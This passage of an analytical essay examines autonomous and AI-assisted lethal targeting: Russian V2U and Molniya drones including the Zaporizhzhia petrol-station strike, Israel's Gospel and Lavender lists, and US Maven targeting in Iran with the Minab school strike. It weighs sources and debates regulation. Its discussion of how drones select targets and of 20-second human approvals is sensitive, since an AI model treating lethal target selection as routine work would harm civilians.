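People therefore chose the bases and, according to the SBU, the aircraft. If a drone without a signal could have picked any bomber on the airfield, it would have selected its own target from a class, but in unusually easy conditions. Bombers are military by nature, and these were parked in the open, where satellites could photograph them days beforehand. The operation is good evidence that software can help finish an attack deep inside enemy territory, but weak evidence that software chose what to attack.

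### Ukrainian drones that select targets

Some Ukrainian claims extend to target selection. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a battlefield test from about two years earlier. The manufacturer said ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

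If this happened as described, it was an autonomous attack on people. The instruction to destroy everything would also be an alarmingly broad target profile, and the area would have to be free of civilians, the wounded and anyone trying to surrender. But the claim comes from a company that makes such drones, and Small Wars Journal adds "if true". Flight recordings could show whether the drones had a working link and what their software had classified before each attack.

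Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from these tests by late August 2026. His statement is evidence of the tests, and he had little obvious reason to invent it because it could invite criticism abroad, but it does not show how well the systems distinguish between targets.

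### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that first appeared in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took captured examples apart and announced that June that the drone's key feature was "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets", according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The agency also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a two-way link, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that a pilot could use it to fly the drone manually. Either the drone or a person might therefore have selected the early V2U's targets.

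Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2U drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and at people in a market. He thought the drones had detected the crowd and attacked it on their own. Long War Journal noted that this account assumes the targets were civilian and the drones identified them without human help. It also suggested that the Russians might have set the software to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

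CSIS later presented the incident as a documented case in which the drones left their planned mission and selected new targets as a group. That claim depends on knowing what the planned mission was, and CSIS names no source for it. CSIS also writes that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, so a pilot could have been steering one or more of the seven drones in May. The market attack may have been autonomous, but the evidence for that is weak.

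Stronger evidence came later that year. In Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov says that Ukrainians had found at least three V2Us without a modem. CSIS dates such finds to October and November and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The missing modems are good evidence that the drones had no communication link, but an investigator would still need the software to be sure that they searched for targets rather than flying to coordinates.

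The change was also not permanent. On 26 February, Beskrestnov reported V2Us with a new kind of modem, a mesh modem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones*. Mesh modems pass signals from one drone to the next, and Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* says that the Russians use such networks to control drones in real time. A missing modem therefore shows only what one drone could do on one day, not that every V2U is autonomous.

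It is also unclear what the designers trained the V2U to attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that software can recognise howitzers and armoured vehicles fairly easily because they look distinctive, but that both armies also travel to the front in ordinary cars. A camera could identify a car as military only if it saw soldiers getting in. A commander who sends a V2U to attack vehicles on a road to the front accepts that it may hit civilians.

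Much of what the public knows about these drones comes from Beskrestnov, who inspects the wreckage himself and advises Ukraine's defence ministry. He is well placed to see whether a modem is missing, but less so to know why a group of drones dived at a market. Outlets that repeat his view do not add independent evidence for it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

By July 2026 the Russians had put similar equipment into the Molniya. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's 3 July warning that Russia was using the new version in large numbers against the city. He told residents that handheld drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer protect them.

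On 6 July a drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, sets out their reasons for calling the drone fully autonomous:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
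- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones.
- The data on one computer were unencrypted, and experts found stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.

The radio silence is the most valuable of these observations because it concerns the flight that killed people. Much of the rest comes from other drones. Reporters photographed the computers inside two unexploded drones that Ukrainian officials showed them, but the investigation includes no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage. It is reasonable to assume that drones in the same campaign carried the same equipment, but V2Us found a few months apart had different modems, so the assumption could be wrong.

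The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product. This confirmation came from outside Ukraine but covers only the hardware. The public still depends on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the code to know what it contains. Those officials want tighter export controls, so they have an interest in showing that Western chips help to kill civilians.

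Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that another intercepted Molniya had a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover. It seems odd to booby-trap a drone but leave its software unencrypted. The designers may have been rushed, as the system was apparently still experimental, and they may have trusted the explosive to destroy the data.

The investigators believe that the software was searching for propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. On this account, news reports that the software chose the point of impact are slightly wrong, because it chose a tank that the drone never reached.

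Accounts also differ over what people had chosen before launch. Meduza and The Insider write that operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that they sent it to the "general vicinity" of the station. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, states that the drone itself selected the station, but nothing in the more detailed accounts supports that.

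*Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes another drone strike on a petrol station in the city three days later, which killed one person. Repeated strikes on petrol stations could mean that commanders were ordering them one by one, but they could equally mean that drones were searching the city for propane tanks, which are often found at petrol stations.

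### Full autonomy or partial autonomy

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Yet Reuters said the same month that there was no known use of fully autonomous weapons on people.

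These statements can all be defended because they rest on different definitions. The Zaporizhzhia drone counts as "fully autonomous" if the term means that nobody could intervene after launch. Under a definition that excludes any human part in choosing the target, it does not count if operators had named the station. The drone can also be said to have killed people without being used "on people", because the software was apparently aiming at a tank and the three victims were nearby. The evidence for the Kargu-2 is too weak to call such use "known", and the evidence for the Bakhmut test is strong enough only for readers who trust the manufacturer.

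The official definitions give different results too, depending on which account of the launch is correct.

| Definition | If operators named this station | If operators named only the area |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could approve or stop the attack | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |
| Pentagon directive | Arguably semi-autonomous, if the station's tanks count as a specific group that an operator selected | Autonomous |
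| Geneva report of September 2026 | Possibly within the exception for a specific group of targets | Autonomous |
| China's definition of 2018 | Outside it, unless the drone learned in flight and met the other conditions | The same |

A comparison with older weapons supports the case for partial autonomy. Some cruise missiles have long compared a camera view with a stored picture to find the right part of a building that planners had selected. If a Russian planner selected this station and the software only had to find a tank there, the drone did something similar with cheaper parts. The comparison fails if the planner had no particular tank in mind or did not know whether the station had any. In that case, the software chose an object that no person had considered, though within a very small area.

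A clause written for a formation of tanks, and probably not with petrol stations in mind, could therefore exclude a strike like this one from the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon. Ireland's objection about the passage of time also has less force here, because a petrol station does not move. But the people at the pumps change every few minutes, and an assessment made before launch does not account for who is there when the weapon strikes.

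### Who decided that the station would be hit

If the more detailed accounts are right, a person decided to attack the station. The commander who authorised the attack, whose name is not public, chose a place where anyone would expect civilians. The operator programmed the flight and could not intervene after launch. The designers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks, which are civilian equipment in most places and explode when hit. This differs from training it to recognise armoured carriers. The designers could foresee that people would often be close to the targets, even if they had never heard of this station.

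Nobody chose the spot where the drone exploded. It hit the wrong place because its software could not steer around a building. The designers should have tested for this weakness, and the commander accepted it, knowingly or not, when he sent an experimental weapon into a city. A pilot with a live picture might have flown around the building. He might also have seen the people and either turned away or attacked anyway. With or without a pilot, the strike would have been hard to justify unless the station was supplying Russia's enemy with fuel, and the commander's legal liability would depend largely on what he knew.

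The answer changes if operators named only the area. The commander would then have decided that the drone should attack propane tanks somewhere in that part of the city, and the software would have chosen which ones. He would still have had a good idea of the possible targets, because few places in a city have large propane tanks. He would have accepted an attack on one of several petrol stations without knowing which.

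Ukrainian investigators may already be able to tell which account is correct. The stored terrain pictures were meant to keep the drone on its route, so they should show whether that route ended at one station or covered a wider area. If Ukraine published the pictures and the list of target classes, outside experts could check how much of the choice of target the Russian operators had left to the software.

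## Target lists approved by people in Gaza and Iran

At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, nobody could approve or stop the strike once the drone was in the air. Israel and the United States have instead used software to propose targets. A person approves each one, and an aircraft or missile then hits the approved location. Specialists call this decision support. A person has selected the target, so the weapon, which may be an ordinary bomb, is not autonomous. All these strikes would count as under human control if an operator's approval were enough.

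### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches surveillance data for buildings and other structures that militants may be using and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said it produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that his forces attacked half of them. Before that, he said, analysts had found about 50 a year in Gaza. A former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found after the 2021 war that Israeli intelligence had discarded the files on objects that analysts had examined and rejected as targets, so the software had examples of targets but none of non-targets.

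*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, describes the Lavender system, which lists people. Common Dreams reports that Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of AI-generated targets. According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of those characteristics they shared. Fortune (2024) adds that the training data included some civil defence workers. At one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people.

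The officers said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and still gave officers sweeping approval to use its lists. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, only to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and this check would not have removed any of the men among them.

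The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine every target. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender's existence. The two accounts conflict more over what the software does than over how officers used it, because officers can skip an independent examination that the army requires.

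None of the six officers is named, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The Guardian published the same allegations, but it got the testimony from +972, so its report is not independent confirmation. Six first-hand accounts are still better evidence than one, and some of the officers described their own conduct unfavourably. The army could settle how long approvals took by releasing its computer logs. Checking the 10% figure would also require the sample behind it and the reviewers' definition of a militant.

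### The score and the choices around it

Whether a score of 80 makes someone a target depends on the threshold the army sets. One of the officers told +972 that the length of the list kept changing with that threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police and civil defence workers. The reported error rate therefore applies to only one threshold.

People also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A third program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when a listed man returned home. Strikes there were likely to kill civilians, because his family was often with him. Officers also said the army generally used unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive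 ones. The military says it attacks only military targets and respects proportionality.

A hypothetical example separates the effect of the score from the effect of these choices. Suppose an air force bombs 100 listed men at home, ten of whom were listed by mistake, and each bomb also kills five civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians: the ten men and 500 others. A perfect reviewer or a perfect classifier would keep the ten men off the list and save 60 of these civilians. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants, because commanders had decided to bomb homes and to accept five civilian deaths in each.

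Whoever sets an allowance of 15 civilian deaths for any junior militant judges proportionality for a whole class of attacks before anyone knows who is in the house. The officer who then approves a name acts last, but other people have already made most of the decision, much as they had for the operator who typed the commander's limits into the drone at 14:05.

### American strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They carried out over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, according to *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign.

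Officials have confirmed that AI supported the targeting. The main system was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and suggested munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference, where he was unlikely to dwell on failures.

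Cooper said that month that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. In April he said that people were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Both statements would be true whether an officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target. The first day's average pace of one target every 86 seconds does not show how long officers spent on each, because many teams worked in parallel and staff had prepared some of the targets long before the war.

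Claude's role is known only from press reports. The Anthropic model, which is the subject of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, reportedly runs inside Maven. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of Maven, so it did not necessarily perform every task attributed to the system. No public evidence shows how many of the targets struck were first suggested by software, or how often officers rejected a suggestion. Anthropic's contractual exception for lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have prevented these uses, as long as a person approved each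 strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016.

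President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence, for the strike on a school in Iran. In March a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

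Accounts of AI's part in the mistake differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades and that the Pentagon used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an over-reliance on AI. According to details relayed in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some analysts had noticed the school's walls, separate entrances and playground, but nobody had entered this in the main targeting database.

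These accounts are compatible, because "over-reliance on AI" could mean that software proposed the school as a target, that it moved an old entry up the list, or that staff assumed it had already checked the site. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to KEYT. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a spokesman said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by late November, so the claim about AI still rests on anonymous accounts.

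Using more software might also have prevented the strike. An internet search would have found the school. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something seems wrong. It is unclear whether anyone did so here.

Human approval failed in this case whatever the software did. If Cooper's description is accurate, a person made the final decision, but the file described a military site and would have done so whether or not children were inside, so the method did not track their presence in Nozick's sense. The approval does not make the strike lawful. Just Security argues that the school was not a military objective, however confident officers were that it was. Whether the officers broke the duty to take precautions depends on what checks were feasible.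 Because the target could not move, they had more time to check than most attackers do.

### Ten minutes in an empty square

People can exercise more judgement when they use an autonomous weapon than when they approve a target list. Suppose a reconnaissance crew has watched a patch of desert 500 metres square for an hour and seen no civilians. Soldiers have closed the only road. The commander expects enemy armoured carriers to cross the patch, and heavy jamming rules out a remotely piloted drone. At 14:00 he authorises a munition to attack one carrier inside the square. The munition needs no further approval to strike, and it must shut down at 14:10.

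The short time makes his assessment of the area more reliable, but only if he also knows its surroundings, because people and vehicles could enter from there. In ten minutes a person can walk about 800 metres, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres. The empty ground also reduces mistakes. If the square holds two carriers and three other objects that the sensors can detect, more than 99% of selections would be right at the high threshold from the earlier example, compared with 41% in the area where targets were rare.

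This commander exercises more judgement over the attack than an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name belongs to a man. The commander knows what is there and who might be hurt, and he has chosen the limits. The officer knows little about the person he is condemning and reportedly has not examined why that person is on the list. But the officer can still refuse, whereas nobody could stop the munition in the desert if the carrier's crew climbed out with their hands up at 14:06.

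The comparison also sets one of the best uses of autonomy against one of the worst forms of approval. An officer with a live picture, the underlying intelligence and twenty minutes to think would have more control than either person in the comparison. An autonomous weapon sent into a city, as in Zaporizhzhia, has none of the advantages of the empty square. A commander who can watch an area that closely can often choose the target himself, so armies may rarely use autonomous weapons in such conditions.

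### Whether to regulate decision support

The Geneva talks don't cover Lavender and Maven as long as a person approves each strike. Governments discuss such systems separately. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

Supporters of regulating only autonomous weapons can argue that this limit makes an agreement possible. Decision support ranges from Lavender to a digital map, and a treaty covering all of it would affect nearly every military headquarters. They can add that existing law already covers careless approvals, because the person who approved the target had a duty to verify it and could have refused, and a court can ask what that person knew. On this view, the remedy for 20-second approvals is to enforce Article 57, while autonomous weapons need new rules because nobody is there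 to refuse.

Those who would include decision support reply that leaving it out gives armies an easy way around the rules. An army could keep the software and add an officer to press a button, which would change the system's legal category but hardly change who is killed. Such an officer would not satisfy Article 36's original 2013 demand, which required people to know why a system proposes a particular object. The case for wider rules is stronger still if software also helps judge whether a strike is legal, because the person approving the strike is supposed to make that judgement. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon's software reportedly does this in Iran.

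The second group is right that approval alone is a poor test, but that does not mean one treaty should cover both. States could write separate rules for target lists that require a record of who set the threshold and the civilian allowance, and that give whoever approves a strike access to the underlying intelligence. The rules could also limit the age of the information, as the Geneva draft of December 2025 recommends for autonomous weapons. In Minab, officers apparently used a description that had been wrong for about ten years. A rule that entries lapse unless an analyst confirms them against recent imagery would have required someone to look at the school again before keeping it on the list.
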